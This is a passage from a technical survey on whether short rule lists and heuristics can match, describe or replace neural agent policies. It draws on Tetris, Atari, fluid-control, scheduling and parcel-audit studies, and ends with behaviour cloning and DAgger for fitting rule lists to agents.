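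All of these are single decisions, whereas an agent makes many in a row, each of which changes the situation for the next. The best evidence on such sequences comes from Tetris, where the player places falling pieces to fill complete rows. The game has about 7 × 2²⁰⁰ states. Even when the whole sequence of pieces is known in advance, clearing the most rows is an NP-complete problem, so no fast general method is known.

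*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016) reports that most individual moves are nonetheless easy. A falling piece typically has 17 possible placements. Algorta and Şimşek (2019) report in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* that removing every placement that another one dominates leaves a median of three, and using cumulative dominance leaves a median of one. In at least half of all moves, then, knowing which features are good or bad and how they rank in importance is enough to choose a placement.

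*Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) supports this with evidence from learning. Its algorithm first focuses on learning whether each feature is good or bad. Across 100 repetitions in Tetris, it learned faster and played better than the other methods that also had to learn this, and it soon came close to a method that was given this information in advance.

None of this proves that a short rule list would play Tetris well. The dominance tests rely on features that people designed by hand, such as the number of holes in the stack. They also identify the moves that a good weighted sum would reject, and a weighted sum is not a rule list. Pierre Dellacherie, a self-described average player, wrote one with six features:

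−4 × holes − cumulative wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

Dellacherie's Tetris controller cleared 660,000 rows per game on average. Two later controllers, with a few more features and automatically tuned weights, averaged 35 million and 51 million. Part of the gap exists because Dellacherie's version of the game had stricter rules. But a policy can choose most moves well and still score much lower, because one bad placement can spoil many later ones.

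### The case for optimization

Critics of the heuristics programme have attacked the contest, the explanation and the way its winners were chosen.

Ordinary regression is easy to outperform because its weights are unconstrained. In Şimşek's data, regularization raised the linear rule's average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with the original numbers and by 0.5 with yes-or-no cues, though in one dataset the gain was as high as 19%. An average gain of half a point would not close the three-point gap in the 1999 comparison, although the two averages cover different collections of data.

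In 2003, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger competitors on picking the larger of two German cities: a neural network, two methods that compare new cases with stored examples, and a decision-tree algorithm. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when it learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when it learned from more. Brighton later found that the test cases had included the training cases, which rewards a model for memorizing. When he tested only on new cases, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

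Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, extended the test to house prices, the lifespans of mammals and the biodiversity of the Galápagos islands. Take-the-best beat a nearest-neighbour classifier and two tree-learning algorithms at most sample sizes, so its success does not depend on weak competing methods. It may still depend on small samples, since the largest training set had only about 80 cities, while a log of the robot's behaviour has 10,000 states.

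*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalyzes the house-price data and reports that take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training cases but lost to it after 100.

Parpart and colleagues object mainly to the explanation. In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible, and then adjusts it to the data. Their model assumes that the learner knows the direction of each cue and expects its weight to be close to zero. The parameter η sets how far from zero a weight may plausibly lie. When η is very large, the prior has almost no influence and the model behaves like regression. As η shrinks towards zero, all the weights shrink too, but their ratios approach one. A comparison between two options depends only on those ratios, so in the limit the model counts cues, which is tallying. A second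 model, whose prior suppresses information about how the cues depend on each other, links regression to take-the-best in a similar way.

Each heuristic is therefore one end of a scale, with regression at the other. On the same 20 datasets, the best version of the tallying model always lay between the two, whatever the size of the training set. Parpart and colleagues conclude that it is never best to ignore information entirely, and that it is better to use all of it but give it less weight. They think heuristics do well because the assumptions built into them happen to suit many environments, not because they are simple.

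This result seriously weakens the stronger claims that less is more, but it weakens the practical case for short lists less. The best η is easy to identify from the test results, but a learner has to choose it beforehand, often from little data. The best-performing model is also a set of finely adjusted weights, which are harder to read than a rule list. A user who needs to read the policy may accept a small loss of accuracy, and Parpart and colleagues provide a way to measure that loss.

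Heuristics can also serve as a starting point for regression. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2022) introduced models whose weights shrink towards a heuristic instead of towards zero. For take-the-best, the target weights are powers of two, like the robot's 8, 4, 2 and 1. When the penalty was too strong, standard regularized regression did no better than guessing on an example dataset, while the new models reduced to a sensible heuristic. With more data, their weights can move away from the heuristic.

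Another charge is that the right heuristic is chosen after the fact, because there are so many simple rules that at least one will fit almost any dataset. Hilbig and Richter remarked that heuristics look much less simple once the work of choosing one is included. In *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011) answer that every theory has this problem. For example, someone who believes that the mind uses a single neural network for everything must still explain how it finds new parameters for each new task. Brighton and Gigerenzer add that Hilbig and Richter gave no evidence that choosing a heuristic has to be complicated.

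The reply is fair but leaves the question open. In 2022, Wang and colleagues still thought that research had made little progress on how people choose among heuristics, beyond learning from their own past successes. The known conditions also don't always predict which method will do best, as the test against the greedy version showed. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 1999 comparison, because it used the same heuristics on all 20 datasets and learned only the details from each. For machine-made rule lists, the problem is easily fixed by choosing the list on one part of the data and testing it on another.

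Resource-rational analysis instead treats heuristics as a product of optimization. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, define the best heuristic for a given mind and environment as the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the time and computation it uses. They consider only procedures that the mind can run.

Todd and Gigerenzer had criticized an older form of this idea, in which a mind calculates whether each further piece of information is worth the time and effort of getting it. Such a mind needs even more knowledge and computation than a mind without limits. They wrote that this lets unbounded rationality "sneak in through the back door". The objection is much weaker if the optimizing happens beforehand, through evolution, learning or an engineer's work, and the mind only runs the result.

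Engineers can use heavy optimization to find a simple heuristic, and they usually do so with rule lists for agents. A computer may spend hours searching through millions of candidate lists for one that a person can read in ten seconds. Engineers still disagree about how much the limit on length reduces accuracy in a particular task.

### What short lists can and cannot express

Rivest's paper on decision lists helps explain why a short list can be learned from few examples. There are not many of them, so it is unlikely that a bad one will fit the data by luck. Suppose a list comes from a family of *H* possible lists and gives the right answer in *m* independently drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is then no more than ε, provided that

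m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose each list has three rules and a default, with one condition per rule, and there are ten yes-or-no features and two possible actions. Each feature gives two conditions, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 ways to fill the three rules and 2⁴ ways to assign the actions, which makes 109,440 lists. If one of these lists agrees with an agent in all of 292 randomly drawn states, that is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its fidelity over states of that kind is at least 95%. Consecutive steps of a single run do not count as independent draws, and the guarantee is useless if no list in the family fits the agent.

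Parity is the classic example of a function that no list of short rules can compute. Suppose a hallway light has ten switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. A rule that mentions nine switches or fewer leaves at least one free, and flipping that switch changes the correct answer, so the light is on in exactly half of the cases the rule covers. If that rule comes first in the list, it gives the wrong answer in half of those cases. To avoid this, the first rule would have to mention all ten switches, and it would then cover only one of the 1,024 possible settings. So no list with at most nine conditions per rule can compute the parity of ten switches, however long the list is.

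A short rule list cannot come close to matching parity either. Each later rule applies only to the cases that earlier rules leave over, and after a few rules those cases are still split almost evenly between the two answers. Three rules and a default match parity in less than 51% of the settings, however many conditions each rule has.

Parity is an extreme case, but ordinary behaviour can also require many rules. Lichtman's forecast is easy to state, since it predicts a win when at least eight of 13 keys are true, but listing every combination of eight keys would take 1,287 rules. In both examples, a single rule is enough if the vocabulary includes the right feature, such as "the number of raised switches is odd" or "the number of true keys". Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules, described earlier, shortened their lists in this way.

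Slanted boundaries are another common difficulty. The robot should leave for the charger when its charge is barely enough for the trip, so the right battery threshold rises with distance. Rules that compare battery and distance with fixed numbers can only approximate that slanted boundary with many small steps. Again, one rule would be enough if the vocabulary included the charge left after the trip.

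*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies decision problems in which the best action changes in an orderly way with the state, as when a robot should drive more slowly the closer people are. It argues that the best policy then divides the states into regions whose number depends on the number of actions, even if there are countless states. Having few regions helps keep a rule list short but doesn't guarantee it, because even two regions can require a long list if the border between them is slanted or curved.

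*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives a more general reason to expect that simple models exist. It considers the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given kind that perform nearly as well as the best one. If this set is large, and simple models are spread widely enough among the complex ones, the set probably contains a simple model. Its size is usually hard to measure, but the paper reports that when it was large, different learning algorithms tended to perform about equally well. So if a neural network, a regression and a decision tree all score about the same, an engineer has some reason to search for a short rule list. This is only a hint, because the scores could be similar for other reasons.

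### Simple tasks and simple policies

Nearly all of this evidence is about how well simple rules perform tasks. Take-the-best predicts which city is larger, and the dominance tests find good moves in Tetris. The Rashomon argument is also about whether some simple model performs well. An agent that performs well on a simple task may still behave in a complicated way.

When the robot has two equally long routes, a rule list can succeed by always turning left. The network's choice may depend on the lighting, the last few turns and accidents of its training, and training never rewarded it for being more consistent. A four-line rule list would work well as a replacement here, while a surrogate that faithfully reproduces the network's choices might need hundreds of rules.

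A large Rashomon set can even make a network's policy harder to describe. The set contains many good policies, including simple ones, and the network could have learned any of them. If training doesn't reward simplicity, there is little reason to expect that the network learned a simple one.

Conversely, an agent that always carries on is easy to describe in one line, however hard its task is and however badly it performs. One of the Atari networks discussed earlier behaved this way.

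Dominance partly links the two questions. When one action is better in every respect, a competent agent will usually take it and a sensible rule list will usually choose it too, so their agreement mostly shows that both are competent at the task. In a task like Tetris, where dominance decides many moves, a surrogate could have respectable average fidelity without capturing anything specific to the agent. Fidelity in states where no action dominates is a better test of whether the list describes this agent or only the task.

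## Cases in which rules matched, beat or lost to complex models

Whether a simple rule can compete with a complex model depends on the task, the complex model and how broadly one defines "rule". The earliest tests concern prediction, while the most recent involve agents whose policies are programs that a language model wrote.

### Three early results from prediction

In 1993 Robert Holte tested classifiers that use a single feature. His method, 1R, predicts the most common class for each value of a feature and keeps the feature whose rule makes the fewest errors. On most of 16 widely used datasets, it was only a few percentage points less accurate than a leading decision-tree program. A year later, Tapio Elomaa replied that differences of this size were still significant and questioned how representative the datasets were. One-feature rules remain a useful baseline.

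In 2009, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested an even simpler rule, which divides money equally among all available assets. They compared it with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets of investment returns, and no model consistently did better on new data. They estimated that a standard optimizer would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets. Two years later, Tu and Zhou combined the equal split with optimized portfolios, and the mixtures beat the equal split alone in most of their tests. Similarly, Parpart and colleagues found that the best model lay between tallying and full regression.

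The third case is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2018 Dressel and Farid predicted reoffending from age and number of prior convictions alone. They were right in about 67% of cases, against 65% for COMPAS. The short rule list by Angelino and colleagues, described at the start, was also about as accurate as COMPAS. But in 2019 Barenstein found an error in the public dataset behind these comparisons. The dataset included over 40% more reoffenders than it should have, which raised their share from about 36% to 45%. At the corrected rate, predicting that nobody reoffends would be right about 64% of the time. Simple rules may still match COMPAS on corrected data, but that is less of an achievement than it seemed.

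### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for each game and makes the player start over when the character dies. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, rule-based bots beat neural networks by a large margin. The winner, AutoAscend, was a large hand-written program with separate routines for fighting, exploring and handling items. No entrant came close to finishing the game.

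Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus trained networks on AutoAscend's recorded games in 2023. Their best network beat earlier neural agents but not AutoAscend itself, and they concluded that larger networks alone would not close the gap. When the BALROG benchmark for language models appeared in late 2024, the best model made less than 2% progress through NetHack. Both results are too old to show how the models of late 2026 would compare with AutoAscend.

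### A perfect score in Breakout

A bot like AutoAscend takes people a long time to write and maintain. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs, have made this much less work. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes an experiment that began as maintenance work. Weng wanted lightweight players for testing a library of game environments, and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write them without neural networks.

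Weng calls the method heuristic learning. The coding agent writes a policy as ordinary code, runs full games, looks through the logs and videos for the cause of each failure, and edits the code. The language model's weights never change, and the finished program plays without the model.

In the Atari game Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Predicting where the ball will come down is simple geometry, and an early version that did so scored 387. It was already good at returning the ball, but the ball had settled into a loop in which it hit no new bricks. Three further changes brought the program to the maximum score:

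| Score | What the coding agent added |
|---|---|
| 387 → 507 | If 1,024 steps pass without a point, shift the aim by up to 12 pixels, so that the ball leaves its loop |
| 507 → 839 | If the ball is fast and low, aim only three steps ahead of it, because the paddle had been running too far |
| 839 → 864 | After the first wall of bricks, reduce the shift as the ball comes near, and allow for the paddle's one-step delay |

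The program scored 864 in all three test games. The command that reproduces this result sets 14 numbers in the policy, including the 1,024 steps and the 12 pixels. Each change is an if-then rule that an engineer can read and question. The first rule also needs a history feature, the number of steps since the last point.

This version found the ball and the paddle by reading the game's memory, which a network trained on screen images cannot do. The coding agent later replaced the memory reading with a detector based on screen colours, and the image version scored 864 after 14,504 steps of its own. Weng warns against describing this as learning Breakout from images in 14,504 steps, because the program already had the geometry and the loop-breaking rule.

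A year earlier, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, had used a language model to revise Python programs for three Atari games. They counted the lines of code and compared the scores with those of PPO and DQN, two standard algorithms for deep reinforcement learning:

| Game | Lines of code | Program | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
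| Pong | 131 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Breakout | 125 | 353 | 443 | 302 |
| Space Invaders | 146 | 1,200 | 939 | 1,383 |

The programs received the position, size and speed of every object, which a network trained on images has to infer. The researchers also wrote the starting code, which was 49 to 117 lines long, and suggested strategies such as tunnelling through the bricks.

The language model took 43 minutes to produce the Pong program, while PPO took nearly two and a half hours. But the speed comparison depends on the implementation. The Breakout program took an hour and a half, while a highly optimized version of deep reinforcement learning reached about 450 points in 33 minutes.

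### When a simulator does part of the work

Ant is a simulated four-legged body with eight motorized joints. Its controller has to make it run forward without falling. Codex began with a rhythmic gait in which each leg follows a wave, with the left and right legs in opposite phase. A simple feedback law pulls the joints towards the wave. This controller scored 2,291 on average. A more complicated wave and corrections for turning raised the score to 3,162.

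Most of the remaining gain came with planning. At every step, the program uses its own copy of the physics simulator to test dozens of small corrections to the gait over several steps ahead, then applies the first action of the best sequence. Planning and further tuning raised the average to 6,005 over five episodes, which Weng places in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results. A program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, also plans with the simulator and averaged 11,837.

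These programs succeeded without neural networks, but they are weak evidence for rules. The gait alone reached about half the final Ant score. The full controller needs an accurate model of its own body, which a PPO network does not. Even someone who read every line would have trouble predicting the next action, because it depends on the outcome of dozens of simulated trials.

Weng then ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games with nobody stepping in. Each game had six runs, three from screen images and three from the game's memory, making 342 in all. Weng measured the results with a score that compares each game with a human baseline, and took the median over games:

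| | After about 1 million steps | After about 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Programs using images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Programs using game memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, two implementations | clearly lower | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The programs improved faster at first, but PPO overtook them. Weng also reports a median of 1.18 for the programs using only the best of the six runs in each game, which favours them because the best run includes some luck. PPO was much stronger in games such as Video Pinball and Road Runner, while the programs did relatively well in Tennis and Skiing. The step counts exclude the computing that the coding agent used to read logs and write code.

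One run scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for requiring long sequences of correct moves before any reward. The program stored a route of 86 combined actions and replayed it from a fixed starting point. Its actions did not depend on what happened in the game, so a small change early on could have ruined the rest. Weng presents this run as a boundary case and concludes that such games need planning, search and ways to recover from failure, beyond ordinary if-else code.

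### Fluids: the same simulation budget for both sides

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tested coding agents under stricter conditions. The agents wrote controllers for 13 simulated fluid problems, such as using small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. They could not copy the simulator to look ahead, read its hidden variables, change the reward or train a network. They had the same total number of simulation steps as reinforcement learning, and steps spent on failed controllers counted toward that total.

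The best program scored higher than the best of three deep reinforcement learning algorithms on eight problems, about the same on two and lower on three. In a turbulent channel, the program cut drag by nearly 40%, while the best network cut it by roughly 30%.

Some of these controllers are very short. One problem asks the controller to keep the variable x of a chaotic system, the Lorenz attractor, below zero. With ẋ for the speed at which x is changing, the printed controller amounts to this rule list:

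- if x is above −6.08, take action 2;
- if x + 0.77ẋ is above −5.83, take action 0;
- otherwise, take action 2.

It also holds each choice for one extra step. The second condition is based on a forecast and fires when x is still low but rising fast.

The controller for a mixing problem is shorter still. It takes one action for 42 steps, another for 42 steps, then the first again. The controller for a vibrating cylinder also follows a fixed schedule. Neither uses measurements of the fluid, so both share the weakness of the Montezuma route. Other controllers are formulas with no if-then structure. The one for calming waves on a falling liquid film adds up four measures of the wave's shape upstream, waits 11 steps for the wave to reach the jets, then pushes against it.

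Two tests of robustness gave mixed results. On the cylinder, the program scored slightly below the best network in the standard 80-step test. In a longer test of 400 steps, the PPO controller became unstable soon after step 80, while the program and another network stayed stable. But the program scored −0.62 when moved unchanged to a faster flow, and needed further search to reach 0.24.

The outcome also depended heavily on which coding agent wrote the rules. Garnier and colleagues gave four agents the same instructions and budget on seven of the problems. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged a normalized score of 1.13, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.50. A poor result with rules may therefore reflect a poor search for rules.

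The cylinder program and the PPO network also chose different actions. In 400 recorded states, the network's action was within 0.05 of the program's only 22% of the time, on a scale from −1 to 1. A program can therefore rival a network's performance without describing its behavior, as in the earlier comparison of return and fidelity.

### Three branches for a factory schedule

In job-shop scheduling, a program a few lines long has beaten complex models. Each job is a series of operations on particular machines, each machine can do one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use dispatching rules for this, such as "take the operation with the shortest processing time first".

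Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, introduced ProRL, a method that searches for a program to choose among five such rules at every step. One program that it found has this form:

- if a weighted sum of five features is above zero, serve the job with the most work remaining;
- if a second weighted sum is above zero, serve the job with the fewest operations remaining;
- otherwise, take the shortest operation.

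The features describe the state of the factory, such as the share of machines that are free. Local search changes the structure of the program, and a statistical optimizer sets the weights.

Hu and colleagues measured how much longer each schedule took than the best known one. ProRL came closer to the best known schedules than any single dispatching rule in all 16 groups of problems in the main comparison. It also beat a PPO network that chose among the same five rules. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were 1.0% longer than the best known, compared with 7.1% for PPO. After 100 practice runs, ProRL did better than a PPO network trained for 10,000.

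This is a fair test of the form of the policy, because both methods used the same actions. But differences in training also explain part of the result. The only reward comes when the schedule is complete, which makes it hard to identify the good choices when training PPO, while ProRL only compares whole schedules. Hu and colleagues also trained both methods separately on each problem. The result therefore shows that a short program can produce a good schedule for a known set of jobs, but not how well it would schedule new ones.

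ProRL did worse against neural schedulers that build or improve the schedule directly. The best of them came closer than ProRL to the best known schedules in 13 of the 16 groups. A conventional solver given an hour per problem was nearly perfect on the smallest problems, where ProRL's schedules were 9% too long, but it did worse than ProRL on the largest.

### Programs against human programmers

Every year, students at Tsinghua University write programs to play a newly invented strategy game. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 12 of these contests into a benchmark called AAArena, with 1,920 archived programs as opponents. A coding agent receives the rules and one middling human program. It can then test its own program in up to 128 matches against opponents of its choice and have it rated against the whole field up to 16 times. The agent's final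 score is the best of these ratings.

Claude Opus 5.5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, took first place in six of the 12 games. None of the seven models tested took first place in the other six. Their best rank was second in Dorado, a game of mining and combat, but only 15th in LOTA, in which heroes fight along fixed lanes.

Results were generally worse in games with longer rulebooks. To measure length, the researchers rewrote every rulebook in a common formal language and counted the elements in each. At least one model came first in five of the six games with the shortest rulebooks, but in only one of the six with the longest. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since Go, a hard game, has 501 elements by the same count, fewer than half as many as the shortest of these 12 rulebooks.

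Tripling the number of practice matches and ratings helped little in the four games that one model had failed to win. Two of the model's programs did not improve, and the other two moved from 26th to 19th place and from 9th to 6th.

Detailed feedback mattered more. The model won the Pacman contest when it had full replays of its test matches, but came 11th when it learned only whether it had won each one. Replays let the coding agent fix specific mistakes. In Dorado, several heroes at one mine bring in no more gold than the best of them would alone, but the program kept sending groups until the agent corrected this. A later revision concentrated upgrades on two heroes and took the program from 14th to 3rd place. Other revisions made it much worse, and it recovered only because the agent had kept the earlier version.

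AAArena shows that coding agents can write better programs than many people can, but it does not compare rules with neural networks, because all the opponents were programs too. The ratings also guided the revisions, so the final ranks are weak evidence of how the programs would perform against new opponents.

### Rules from expert auditors

Auditors at the logistics company SF Express decide appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. For *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded two of these auditors at work on 555 cases. A language model drafted rules from the recordings, and the team improved them in rounds. In each round, they ran the rules on known cases and grouped the errors by cause: a missing rule, a wrong rule or two rules in conflict. The refined document had 62 rules.

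In one round, accuracy fell from 90% to 70% for a reason that was hard to see. The company's system displays a parcel's current liability code, which the reviewer may have just changed, and the rules treated it as the original code. The fix was to judge by the words in the reviewer's comments instead.

In daily use the rules took the form of 1,193 lines of Python, which ran without a language model. On 993 cases used during development, the results were:

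| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The Python program | 79.6% |
| Approving every appeal | 74.6% |
| The previous system, a language model | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules in its instructions | 69.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with minimal instructions | 43.8% |

Zha and colleagues are cautious about attributing the gap of almost ten points between the program and the same rules as a prompt to the use of code. The program had also gained extensions during 22 days of use, and they did not separate the effect of the code from the effect of these extensions.

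A more informative comparison is with approving every appeal, which was right in 76.6% of 1,462 held-out cases. The program was right in 77.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The program still has some value because, unlike blanket approval, it finds some of the appeals that deserve rejection. But most of its accuracy comes from its default, which approves every case that the earlier rules leave undecided. When the team sent 13–20% of cases to a language model, accuracy fell by one to four percentage points because the model rejected too many appeals.

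On a separate set of 139 cases the order was reversed, and Claude Opus 4.6 without any rules beat the program, 82.7% to 74.1%. The same model had scored only 43.8% on the first set, so the two sets must differ a great deal. Zha and colleagues attribute the program's drop in accuracy to its tuning for the company's normal mix of cases. Giving the model the unrefined first draft of the rules also lowered its accuracy on these 139 cases to 74.1%, perhaps because it followed poor rules in cases it would otherwise have got right.

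The program's measured accuracy may also be too high, by an unknown amount, because the auditors whose decisions counted as correct had seen its recommendation before they decided and may have been swayed by it.

### Rules extracted from a trained network

The programs so far were written to perform a task. A harder test is to extract rules from an existing network and use them to choose the actions. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* to check explanations. If "I push left when the speed is low" describes an agent's behavior well, a controller that follows that rule should perform reasonably well.

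The method takes 10,000 recorded steps, replaces each number with a level such as "low" or "high", and groups similar states. For each action, it keeps the conditions that hold in all the frequent states in a group. If conditions for several actions apply, the method chooses between the actions using weights based on how often the network took each one. If no condition applies, it uses the nearest one.

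In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, rules with about 16 conditions and five levels per feature matched the network's action in 92% of states, and the car reached the top in some episodes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, rules with about 14 conditions and two levels per feature matched it in 73% of states, but the pole soon fell. In LunarLander, rules with about 24 conditions matched it in only 41% of states, and the lander failed to land.

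Terra and colleagues note that a few mistakes in critical states can decide an episode. Balancing a pole leaves little room for error, while a car pushed the wrong way for a moment loses only time. They also blame the rules' limited expressiveness. The right push for a tilting pole depends on its angle and speed together, so the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is slanted too.

These failures are only weak evidence that short rules cannot perform the tasks, because the method copied recorded actions and never adjusted its rules based on the reward.

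The team also tried a practical task, tilting the antennas of seven mobile-phone masts to improve coverage and signal quality. The network earned a reward of 11.08. Rules with 17 conditions earned 10.88, or 98% of that, although they matched the network's action in only 70% of states. A set with 20 conditions matched the network's action in 80% of states but earned only 10.10, so the shorter set is the better replacement for the network even though it describes the network less accurately.

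### Written as rules, but not short

All of these policies consist of readable instructions, but their sizes differ by a factor of several hundred. Many also rely on something outside the rules:

| Policy | Size | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling program | 2 conditions, 3 outcomes | Five ready-made dispatching rules |
| Lorenz controller | 2 conditions, 3 outcomes | The speed of change as a feature |
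| MountainCar rules | About 16 conditions | A nearest match for uncovered states |
| Atari programs by Kuang and colleagues | 125–146 lines | Positions and speeds of all objects |
| Ant controller | A gait formula and a planner | A copy of the simulator |
| Parcel audits | 1,193 lines | Structured records from company systems |

A person can check the scheduling program in a minute, although the weighted sums take longer to understand than a condition like "a person is within three metres". Nobody can hold all 1,193 lines of a policy in mind at once, but an auditor can still find the lines that decided a particular case, which is not possible with a neural network.

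Shortening a long rulebook can reduce its accuracy. At SF Express, accuracy fell from 75–79% to about 67% when a four-rule tree replaced the 62-rule document. The tree had not gone through the usual rounds of testing and repair, so a better short version may exist.

The programs in AAArena also used methods other than plain rules. Yang and colleagues sorted the code of the 84 best programs by type. If-then rules and hand-weighted scores made up 79% of the decision code on average, and searches through maps made up 13%. The rest tried out future moves, assigned units to tasks or estimated hidden information. Within a game, programs with a smaller share of plain rules tended to have somewhat higher ratings, but the link was weak and may not be causal.

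The winning programs worked with features that already held most of the necessary information, such as the position of a ball or the velocity of a fluid near a wall. When such features are missing, somebody has to supply them. Weng, whose method depends on code, could not imagine an agent writing plain Python that recognizes the objects in photographs.

The rule writers could also test their rules many times and see why they failed. Kuang and colleagues found that their Pong program stalled at 7 points when the language model learned only from short stretches of play, and reached 21 once the model also received feedback from full games. A simple result can take a lot of work to produce. Across the 12 games of AAArena, the winning model processed 737 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write.

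The rules did best under the conditions their makers had tuned them for. The parcel program lost its lead on a different set of cases, and the cylinder controller failed in a faster flow until the coding agent revised it. Networks can fail in the same way, as the PPO controller did after step 80, but repairs to rules are easier to follow. When Garnier and colleagues adapted the falling-film controller from five jets to ten, its structure stayed the same and only a few numbers changed, including the delay, which went from 11 steps to 8.

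## Preparing the data: which states to sample and what the rules may mention

Every method for fitting a rule list starts from a table of examples. Each row holds one state and the action the agent chose in it, and each column holds a feature that the rules may use. Someone has to choose the rows and columns before fitting. No fitting algorithm can compensate for a table that lacks the states in which the agent behaves unusually or the features that explain its choices.

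### Small errors add up over a run

The simplest way to fill the rows is to run the agent, record what it does and fit the rules to the record. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Suppose the resulting list disagrees with the agent in 1% of steps, and these errors are independent. The chance that a run of 100 steps has no errors is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a run of 500 steps, it is less than 1%.

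This does little harm to a surrogate, because the agent stays in control. A replacement is exposed to the drift described earlier. It can reach states that are not in the record, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Suppose each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the copy errs with probability ε in the states that the original visits. Over T steps, the copy's total loss can exceed the original's by up to T²ε, because there are T chances to make a first error and each can spoil all the remaining steps. Doubling the length of the run can therefore quadruple the extra loss. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra loss can reach 10, compared with at most 0.1 if errors did not affect later steps.

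The problem appeared in two video games. In a racing game, a simple controller learned to steer from a human driver, but training it on more human laps did not reduce how often it fell off the track. The laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained to imitate a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planning program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of getting free.

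### DAgger: recording the states that the copy reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the original policy and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a copy to this record.
3. Put the copy in control and record the states that it reaches.
4. Ask the original what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to all the earlier data.
5. Fit a new copy to the whole collection and go back to step 3.
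6. After a set number of rounds, keep the copy that does best in validation.

With one lap of new data per round, the racing controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The original policy can also keep control for some of the steps in early rounds. This helped slightly in the Mario game, probably because the data then had fewer copies of the same stuck position.

For DAgger, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states that the copies reach and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the original takes over immediately afterwards. If the warehouse robot enters the wrong aisle and its original network could bring it back in a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If the wrong action breaks the robot, the network can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

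Even this bound is only a guide for rule lists, because its proof requires a learning method with a convex loss, which neither decision trees nor rule lists have. DAgger also cannot reduce ε below the error of the best list of the permitted length.

The way states are collected can make a large difference. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) fitted ordered rule lists to networks in several control tasks. In LunarLander, the lists fitted in one pass crashed the lander at every level of detail, with returns between −467 and −240, even though finer thresholds raised their agreement with the network on held-out states. With DAgger, the return rose from −201 with the coarsest thresholds to 155 with the finest, against 221 for the network, but the finest lists had about 300 rules. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm and can make up for an early mistake,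 both ways of collecting data worked about equally well.

Later theory complicates the original account. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), DAgger did better in many experiments, but the reason may have little to do with the length of the run. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, distinguish two cases. If the copy can represent the original policy exactly, cloning with a suitable loss keeps error from growing with the length of the run. If it cannot, the fitted copy can fall further behind the best available one as runs get longer, and this applies to every method that adds up losses step by step, including DAgger. A four-line list usually belongs to the second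 case, because it can rarely represent a network exactly.

These are worst cases, and real losses can be far smaller. Garrido-Merchán also studied a small key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states, few enough to run the network on every one instead of sampling. The fitted lists had six rules and disagreed with the network in about 5% of states, weighted by how often the network visits them. A worst-case formula allowed a loss of almost 1,000, though the best possible return was 0.81. The lists achieved that best return and did better than the network.

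DAgger has to run the rule list and query the agent about unfamiliar states, so an engineer who has only recorded traces must use cloning. Cloning is also the natural choice for describing the agent's ordinary behavior.

### VIPER: more weight where mistakes are expensive

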